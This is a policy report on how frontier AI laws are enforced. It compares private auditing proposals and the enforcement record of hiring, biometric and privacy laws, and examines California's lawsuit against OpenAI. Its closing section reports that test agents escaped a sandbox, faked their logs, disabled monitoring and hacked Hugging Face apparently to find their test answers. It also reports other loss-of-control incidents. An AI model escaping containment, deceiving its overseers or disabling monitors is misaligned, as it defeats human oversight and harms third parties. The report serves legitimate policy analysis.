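Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, doesn't want a central government regulator either. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such an agency would give every industry threatened by AI one place to lobby for protection. Ball proposes competing private bodies instead, under either federal or state supervision. The plan has seven steps:

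1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private standards bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
2. Developers can choose to seek certification from one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits each developer once a year.
3. A certified developer gains protection from tort suits, which are private claims for injury or loss, when the harm comes from users misusing its models.
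4. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licenses.
5. A developer loses the protection if its own conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the license of a private body that has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

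The last step is meant to stop developers from seeking out the most lenient auditor. If the commission revokes a body's license, every developer that body certified loses its protection, including the careful ones. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid an auditor with a reputation for leniency. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. Even then, the commission might hesitate to use it, because it would punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

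Attorneys general would still have a role under Ball's plan. The protection covers only tort claims over misuse by users, so a state could still sue a certified developer under its consumer-protection statute. Developers would also remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if it escaped during internal testing and defrauded people. In a state version of the plan, the attorney general could have a seat on the commission.

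Joining is optional, so the plan depends on how much developers fear lawsuits, and one that thought such suits were unlikely to succeed could stay out. But a jury could award far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so protection from lawsuits may be a stronger incentive than the state's penalty. Ball also suggests a version in which the full protection ends above a set amount of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. A company could then still face tort suits over most events that count as catastrophic under the frontier laws.

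Ball acknowledges in a footnote that fixed pay scales and slow hiring can keep experts out of government, but adds that the British and American AI Safety Institutes had by most accounts "staffed themselves ably." Ball therefore doesn't list hiring among the problems that only governments have.

Ball's main practical objections are that government agencies adopt new technology slowly, that legislatures underfund them, and that companies won't trust them with sensitive information. Ball's example of underfunding is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties supported the controls, but Ball says the bureau lacked the money to enforce them properly and used outdated computer systems. A new federal AI regulator could have the same problems.

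The point about trust applies especially to attorneys general. A developer may show an auditor a worrying test result that it would never volunteer to an office that could sue over it. But if the auditor doesn't share the result, the state still won't know about it.

### Newsom's order and the laws behind it

California has begun to build a system of private AI auditing. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess the safety of AI models. He also signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

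A week after StateScoop's report, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations, and until December 1, 2027 to complete its first tasks on the auditor registry. It also asked the agency to study whether California should:

- require large frontier developers to have verification organizations on site in their laboratories to carry out periodic audits;
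- require independent verification of their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

The order sets deadlines for state agencies and asks for advice, but it does not require any developer to undergo an audit. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revives parts of a bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

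The recommendations came on November 18 and went further than the order. As summarized in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

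One of the four outside experts was Gillian Hadfield, whose work on competing private regulators was among Ball's main inspirations. California's recommendations still differ sharply from Ball's plan. Ball would let private bodies write the standards and developers decide whether to join, while California would write the minimum standards itself and require verification.

The legislature would have to enact most of these recommendations. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the next governor will be in office for both of the order's deadlines and will decide how hard to push for the recommendations. SB 813 and AB 1405 will remain law whatever the new governor thinks of the order.

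### Who pays the auditors and who checks them

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset that developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies choose. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the auditors, a company could no longer reward a lenient auditor with repeat business.

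Illinois's ban on financial ties between developers and auditors deals with only part of the problem, because the developer still hires the auditor. Ball considers other safeguards, including making auditors sell their shares in AI companies and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the auditors' boards. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink the pool of qualified people, many of whom work at the companies that need auditing.

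Removing the fee wouldn't make an auditor fully independent. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company still controlled what METR saw and could publish. A verification organization would need a legal right to see records and permission to tell the state what it found.

Auditors also need standards to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a federal blueprint published by OpenAI. It argues that the blueprint's obligations have unstated prerequisites and must be met in sequence. Third-party audits are among the requirements that depend on earlier steps. Cotra's doubts about whether anyone can yet measure a model's willingness to undermine human control apply to private auditors as much as to the state.

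Somebody also has to supervise the auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts, and Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditing firms. An AI commission would likewise need staff who could repeat enough of an auditor's work to notice when it was poor.

Licensing auditors may not save the government much supervision, either. In an industry with thousands of companies, supervising ten auditors is far easier than inspecting every company. But the frontier laws cover so few large developers that a state that licensed four auditors would have only a handful fewer organizations to watch.

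An attorney general would gain more from the audit reports themselves. If auditors report that a developer skipped a promised test, the office has a reason to investigate and knows where to look. Private audits would help the office most if it kept its power to sue.

### The European comparison

The European Union already has a central body for the most capable models. Its AI Act makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce many of the rules on other AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that this division causes difficulties with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision. An agent can fall under both the AI Office and a national authority, and uncertainty about which should act may delay intervention.

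Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. A central mandate lets the EU hire one team of experts instead of one for each of its 27 member states, but it doesn't make experts more willing to leave better-paid jobs at AI companies. The EU has also postponed its rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

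A similar delay in the United States would do more damage if Congress had already suspended the state laws. Suppose Congress froze state duties on frontier developers for three years, as the June draft proposed, and the federal center took two years to hire the staff it needed. For most of the freeze, developers would have no state duties and the federal government could not yet check their work.

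## Whether thinly enforced technology laws are obeyed

Critics of the frontier laws expect developers to break rules that hardly anyone is checking. Several older technology laws went years with little enforcement, so they provide some evidence on this. New York City's law on hiring algorithms is the closest match to the frontier laws because it also relies on companies to publish documents about their own systems.

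### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 on July 5, 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, software that scores or ranks applicants for jobs or promotions. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains.

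The auditor compares how often a tool favors people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. The city makes employers publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked whether employers were posting audit reports and notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

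Although the posting rate was only about 5 percent, the researchers did not call this mass disobedience. The law applies only when a tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached another way. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and two employers could use identical software with only one of them covered.

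Wright and colleagues listed seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor. It might have emailed the notice to applicants or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Or it might have done the audit and kept the results private. An outsider who finds nothing therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, an uncertainty the researchers called "null compliance."

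Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs, so the law changed at least one company's behavior without a public penalty.

There is better evidence that some employers broke the law on purpose. Audit providers told interviewers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the results. These accounts are anonymous, and auditors benefit from stricter enforcement, but the clients had a plausible motive. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and posting a bad audit would help the person suing.

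The published results fit this explanation too. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although audit providers said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish them.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 through June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

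The department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential instances. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Their firm sells help with such audits, so it has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement by the city.

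The 17 are potential violations, not companies, and the city did not accept that non-compliance was widespread. But these 32 companies had at least published something, so they were probably among the more careful employers. The comparison also shows that publication leads to enforcement only if someone reads the documents and can recognize a bad one.

The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received almost none; the auditors counted two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The auditors also made test complaints through 311, the city's general hotline, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. Operators sent many of them to other agencies, and one told the caller to take the complaint to the employer. If real callers had the same experience, two complaints would represent about eight attempts in two years. That is still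 very few, so a likelier explanation for the lack of complaints is that rejected applicants seldom know what software assessed them.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that it had received no new resources to fill the gap. It took what Mayuga called an "education-first approach." The city's technology office had experts who could have helped. The department consulted them when it wrote its rules but, according to DLA Piper, not when it judged possible violations. It also did not use its own enforcement workbook.

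Sources disagree about whether the department could have looked for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could act without a complaint but rarely did. If Wright and colleagues are right, more staff would have been of limited help without a change in the law. The auditors' conclusion implies that the city chose to be passive, though a shortage of money influenced that choice.

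### What the city has changed

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations to examine hiring tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified.

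A month later the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who appointed him, has since given the department more money and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

The department now brings bigger cases. In January 2026, it announced a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay that also requires monthly reporting. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that the department also won more than $2.2 million in penalties from an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. Neither case involved a hiring algorithm, and the city does not appear to have announced any penalty under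 Local Law 144.

Enforcement may increase. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's plan for AI relies on enforcing the city's existing laws. A City Council bill from May would put an AI oversight office inside the department, with its own complaint portal. The bill was still in committee in June, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026).

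Some employers may be reacting before any enforcement case. After the Comptroller's audit, DLA Piper told clients to check that their bias audits were adequate, and in November WilmerHale advised clients to inventory their automated hiring tools. Law firms profit from these warnings, but the warnings are also one of the main ways companies learn that an enforcer has become more active. A new survey of employers that found many more audits online would be good evidence that enforcement had been the problem. Until then, Local Law 144 is better evidence that a weak enforcer doesn't know whether companies are obeying the law than that most companies are disobeying it.

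### Texas's biometric law

Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act went more than a decade without a court case, then led to one of the largest privacy settlements in American history. The act requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing their fingerprints, voiceprints or face geometry. Only the attorney general can enforce it. McKool Smith, one of the outside law firms that represented the state, dates the act to 2009, but JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) dates it to 2001.

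Attorney General Ken Paxton brought the first lawsuit under the act in February 2022, accusing Meta of analyzing faces in photographs without permission so that Facebook could suggest whom to tag. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion, which the Texas Attorney General described as the largest settlement a single state had ever won. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and has five years to pay, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

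Paxton's office does not appear to have explained why it waited. Paxton had been attorney general since 2015, so a change of attorney general can't explain the timing. The creation of his specialist privacy team can't explain it either, because he set the team up only eight weeks before the settlement.

Two other changes probably mattered more. People in Illinois had already sued Facebook over the same tagging feature under a similar law, and Hunton notes that the company agreed in 2020 to pay them $650 million. Texas could see that the claim was valuable and that a court had taken it seriously. Texas also hired outside firms, so it didn't need a large technology staff. Paxton sued Google under the same act later in 2022, and Google agreed in 2025 to pay $1.375 billion to settle that case and other privacy claims.

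The possible penalty was large enough to justify this effort. Texas sought up to $25,000 per violation, according to Kaamel's *Meta's Landmark $1.4 Billion Biometric Data Lawsuit Settlement with Texas*. At that rate, 56,000 violations would add up to the $1.4 billion settlement, and the state alleged that Meta had captured the data of millions of Texans. At SB 53's maximum penalty, California would have to prove 1,400 violations to reach the same sum.

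It's harder to say whether companies obeyed the Texas law in the years before the state enforced it. If the state's allegations were true, one of the world's largest collectors of face data ignored it. Other companies may have been more careful. In 2018, when Texas had not yet sued anyone under the law, Google released a popular feature that matched people's selfies to faces in paintings, but withheld it from users in Illinois and Texas, apparently because of those states' biometric laws.

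Delay also makes a penalty cost less. A company that can earn 8 percent a year on its money, and expects to pay $1.4 billion in 13 years, would need to set aside only about $515 million today. The prospect of a huge settlement can still deter a company that expects to be in business for a long time, but less than its size suggests. An executive who expects to leave before the company has to pay may not worry about it at all.

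### Illinois and private lawsuits

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their biometric data, as the Texas act does. Unlike Texas, Illinois gave people a private right of action, with damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

Private lawyers sued Facebook under the Illinois act in 2015, seven years before Texas sued, and needed no decision from an attorney general. But the act had already been law for seven years. A right to sue does little until lawyers notice it and find a case worth the risk. CPO Magazine's *Meta Agrees to Pay $1.4 Billion to Settle Texas Facial Recognition Lawsuit* points out that Texas eventually recovered more than twice as much from the company as the private plaintiffs did, although it calls the Illinois law more stringent.

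The suits spread far beyond technology companies. Many were about time clocks that scanned employees' fingerprints. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people could sue over a violation without showing any further injury. In 2023, it ruled against the restaurant chain White Castle, holding that each new scan of the same employee's finger could be another violation. White Castle estimated that its damages could exceed $17 billion.

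Business groups saw that case as proof that the law had gone wrong. They argue that it exposes ordinary employers to ruinous claims over missing paperwork, pushes them to settle even when nobody has been hurt, and pays lawyers far more than it pays any one victim. In the Facebook case, the judge awarded the lawyers $97.5 million, while people who filed claims received a few hundred dollars each. Critics also object that the law leads companies to keep products out of Illinois, though a privacy advocate might consider that a benefit. In 2024, the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company.

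Despite these costs, the right to sue improves compliance. An Illinois employer that buys a fingerprint clock today has a strong reason to get signed consent forms first, because any employee can sue and the form costs almost nothing. This combination of a right to sue and a cheap form works because each employee knows about the scan and can easily show that the form is missing.

### California's privacy law

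California's consumer privacy law comes closest to ordinary public enforcement, with the attorney general and a specialist agency both bringing cases. The attorney general could enforce it from July 2020. A year later, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75 percent of the businesses his office had warned about violations had fixed them within the 30 days the law then allowed. The rest were still within their 30 days or under investigation. This is the office's own figure and covers only businesses it had warned, but it suggests that many violators will comply after only a warning.

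There were few public penalties before 2025. Attorney General Bonta announced one settlement in 2022, with Sephora for $1.2 million, none in 2023, and two in 2024, with DoorDash for $375,000 and the game company Tilting Point for $500,000. In 2025, Bonta and CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, announced three penalties each. The six ranged from about $345,000 to $1.55 million and totaled about $5.8 million. CalPrivacy's enforcement chief counted a dozen public actions by the two enforcers by the spring of 2026, so about three-quarters of them date from 2025 or later.

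The state found some of these cases through sweeps, in which investigators check many companies in one industry. In January 2024, Bonta's office began checking whether streaming services let customers easily stop the sale of their data. That sweep led to settlements of $530,000 with Sling TV in October 2025 and $2.75 million with Disney in February 2026. Neither enforcer seems to publish how many companies pass its sweeps, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the results.

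Even so, the cases show that companies don't always obey, even when the duty is visible and the penalty is known. The 2022 Sephora settlement showed retailers that California was checking whether they honored browser signals that opt users out of the sale of their personal data. In September 2025, CalPrivacy fined the retail chain Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for ignoring those signals. That same month, three states were still contacting businesses that seemed to disregard opt-out requests. Privacy enforcers have thousands of companies to watch, and many of those companies seem to assume that enforcers will pursue others first.

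### What the better-obeyed laws have in common

Four laws are too few to separate the causes neatly, and nobody has measured compliance with all four in the same way. But four features help explain why compliance differed, and the frontier laws can be compared on each.

| Law | Can outsiders see a breach? | Staff or money for enforcement | Private suits | Maximum payment per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
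| New York City, Local Law 144 | Rarely, because employers decide whether they are covered | No new resources at the start | None | $1,500 a day |
| Texas biometric law | Partly; users can see whether a company asks for consent | Outside law firms | None | $25,000 |
| Illinois biometric law | Often; employees know whether they signed a form | Private lawyers | Yes | $5,000 in damages |
| California privacy law | Often; investigators can test opt-outs | A specialist agency and the attorney general | Only for data breaches | About $8,000 if intentional |
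| California SB 53 | Published documents only | Eight positions requested | None for safety duties | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Published documents only | A new AI unit and a filing office | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

Visibility seems to matter most, because neither private lawyers nor a well-funded agency can sue over a violation that nobody has noticed. Under both frontier laws, anyone can check online whether a company has met its publishing duties, but outsiders can't easily tell what happens inside the company, such as whether it ran the tests it promised.

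Both states have done better on funding than New York City did in 2023. California's governor asked for staff specifically for SB 53, and New York will charge large developers part of the cost of running RAISE. But when the city enforced Local Law 144, it had free access to technical experts and didn't consult them about individual cases. A state with a new AI unit could similarly accept a weak safety framework because nobody with the right training had read it closely.

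Neither SB 53 nor RAISE lets private parties sue to enforce its safety duties. That probably weakens them less than it would weaken a biometric law, because a skipped test for biological-weapons risk has no obvious victim who could sue, unlike a fingerprint scan done without an employee's consent. Illinois-style damages for every user of a model would create plenty of willing plaintiffs, but also the kind of liability that led Illinois to amend its law.

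The penalties in frontier AI laws are high per violation but small relative to the companies that would pay them. An employer that ignored Local Law 144 for a year could owe $547,500 for a single continuing violation, more than half of SB 53's maximum per violation. The city's law applies to employers of every size, while SB 53's heaviest duties fall only on very large companies. The expected penalty also depends on how many violations a court counts. Texas had an advantage against Meta because Meta had millions of users in the state, whereas a frontier developer may violate its framework only once or twice with each new model.

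The best reason to expect more obedience this time is that the frontier laws cover only a handful of well-known companies. The computing and revenue thresholds also leave those companies much less room to argue that the law doesn't apply to them. New York City had to find violators among thousands of employers without knowing which of them used a covered tool, and Wright and colleagues needed 155 students to find 18 audits. RAISE requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves, so New York State will have a list of the companies it covers. Watchdog groups and rivals also read each new framework and system card closely, and the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI took five days.

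But close attention from outsiders only moves the uncertainty that Wright and colleagues described inside the company, where a developer has to decide whether a model's deception of its engineers "materially" increased catastrophic risk, and so whether it was a critical safety incident. The total in California's first annual summary of incident reports, due in January, may be zero. A zero could mean that no incidents occurred, that developers interpreted the definition narrowly, or that someone broke the law.

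## Whether consumer-protection skill carries over: California's case against OpenAI

California's January summary may leave out the best-known AI accident of 2026, because a state official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it. Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI over the accident, under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances. His lawsuit is the best test so far of whether lawyers trained on privacy and advertising cases can handle a case against a frontier developer.

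### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents in an environment that it meant to seal off from the internet. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

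The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking for the answers to their own test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board the agents were using to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets but had not affected its customers' other models and applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

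Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from its own agents. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their report in late August covered 18 days, from June 26 through July 13, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Mission Local also reported that the researchers had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The report therefore explains the agents' actions much better than it explains those of OpenAI's managers. Consumer lawyers routinely ask what managers knew, when they knew it, and what the company was telling its customers at the time.

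### Why the attack fell below the reporting threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares the law's definition of a critical safety incident with the known facts.

| What SB 53 requires | What happened |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or access to model weights, causing death or injury | No known theft of weights, and nobody hurt |
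| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A cyberattack without human oversight, but with limited financial harm |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs |
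| doing so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and | The agents were in a test, but of hacking ability |
| showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

SB 53 was meant to address this kind of attack. Its definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. But the harm was nowhere near large enough to qualify, and the two categories that require death or injury clearly did not apply.

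That left the deception category, which requires all three conditions. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the first was arguable because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found the faked logs, which makes deception easier to show, but its report came out after Snow had testified. The last condition is still a serious obstacle. Arnold and Llerena noted that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and that a break-in with no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

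Snow's reading was therefore defensible, but other readings were possible. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the law has the order backwards. The state wants incident reports to learn whether risks are growing, but a developer must report an incident only after concluding that the risk has grown.

OpenAI disclosed another problem in early October that may fit the definition better. Agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If those agents were doing ordinary work, OpenAI could not rely on the exception for tests. It would still have had to decide whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so the public doesn't know whether OpenAI filed one.

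Legislators set the threshold shortly before they passed SB 53. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to report theft or tampering that could lead to safety risks, but an amendment on September 5 limited this to cases that caused injury or death, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An earlier version would also have sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's original RAISE bill covered a loss of control that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, even if it had not hurt anyone. The Hugging Face attack would have been a strong candidate under that wording, but New York later adopted California's definition.

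State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack if Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in defending the bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, raised a more basic problem at the August hearing: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

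The threshold limits only the duty to report. OpenAI still had to follow its published safety framework. SB 53 requires that framework to cover risks from a model circumventing oversight during internal use, so Snow's conclusion did not prevent Bonta from asking whether OpenAI had followed that framework.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on August 21 it asked California to strengthen the law, becoming the first major developer to call for changes, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for possible serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

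OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would probably include the Hugging Face attack, since the agents opened customer datasets, and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health database. It would not clearly cover a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police, because the model did not have to bypass any security controls. It also appears to leave out the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which involved no outside organization. Yet a model that takes over its developer's infrastructure may be more worrying than one that gets past another organization's password.

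The legislature does not appear to have amended the definition since. Its regular session ended on August 31, ten days after OpenAI made the request. Newsom's executive order in September only asked an agency to study a broader definition. On November 10, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed the reporting of enough information on serious incidents among the things California needed to ensure. Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

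### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta already had an unusual source of influence over OpenAI. The organization began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and attorneys general supervise charities to make sure they use their assets for their stated purposes. California had authority because OpenAI is based there, and Delaware because it is incorporated there. OpenAI needed both states to accept its plan for a more conventional for-profit company that could raise money from investors.

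Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also used the review to raise consumer issues. On September 5, 2025, they wrote to OpenAI's board about how its products interacted with users, especially children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

Both attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025, with conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico story. The committee belongs to the foundation and can block model releases, and its chair can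 attend the company's board meetings. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of its shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also promised to notify Delaware before making major changes to its governance.

These conditions mostly determine who makes safety decisions at OpenAI. They give the states little access to its tests, and neither state got an inspector in the laboratory. The committee's power to stop a release was of little use in July because the agents escaped during testing.

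The agreement makes the lawsuit a less clear test of consumer-protection skill. Bonta's office had spent months reviewing OpenAI's structure and safety promises under its charity-law powers. It could not review Google, Meta or Anthropic this way, because no charity controls them. If the 2025 review was part of why the office moved quickly against OpenAI, the office might be slower against another developer.

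### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation in early September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start." He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 and announced it the next day. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 47 days after the subpoena and four months after Hugging Face announced the attack.

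The cover page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law, the state's main consumer-protection statute, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second law, part of the Civil Code, lets public officials stop a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with rights shared by a whole community or a large number of people. California courts have applied nuisance law to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. Bonta is extending it to AI tests that he says endanger anyone with an internet-connected computer, and a judge may not accept the comparison to lead paint.

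SB 53 is not one of the two laws, and the complaint's introduction does not mention it. News reports describe only the unfair-competition and nuisance claims. SB 53 could still play a part, because California can base an "unlawful" practice claim on the breach of another law. But Bonta chose not to make the state's new frontier law the main basis for its first major case against a frontier developer.

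Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. The dispute over the reporting threshold would have given OpenAI an early defense. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework, and it has a good-faith exception. The Unfair Competition Law lets him challenge any safety statement that is likely to deceive the public, without connecting it to the deaths of more than 50 people. The older laws also let him ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a civil penalty.

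### What Bonta alleges and what OpenAI accepts

The complaint makes its factual claims "based on information and belief," a standard phrase for what a plaintiff believes but may not know directly. No court has ruled on any of these claims. The parties already agree on some, but others are central to the dispute.

| Bonta's allegation | What else is known |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledges that its agents carried out the attack |
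| OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped | OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May; what it understood at the time is unclear |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Bonta says OpenAI admitted this to his office |
| OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled the public | OpenAI has not conceded this |
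| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office |

Bonta contrasts the more than 80 losses of control with the 27 he says OpenAI had disclosed publicly, Xinhua reported. The gap does not prove that OpenAI hid the others, because some may have been minor or confined to its own systems, and the two totals may be based on different definitions of an incident. A judge will need the individual records to determine whether it did, but Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

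According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta concluded that "far more is required" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI had only 47 days after the September subpoena to produce technical records, but a few dozen redacted messages would still be a thin response to a question about more than 80 incidents.

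Bonta also alleges more broadly that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. These allegations are close to a claim under SB 53 that OpenAI broke its published framework. But an internal policy and a published framework can be different documents, so proving that OpenAI broke one would not necessarily prove that it broke the other.

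OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the company said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

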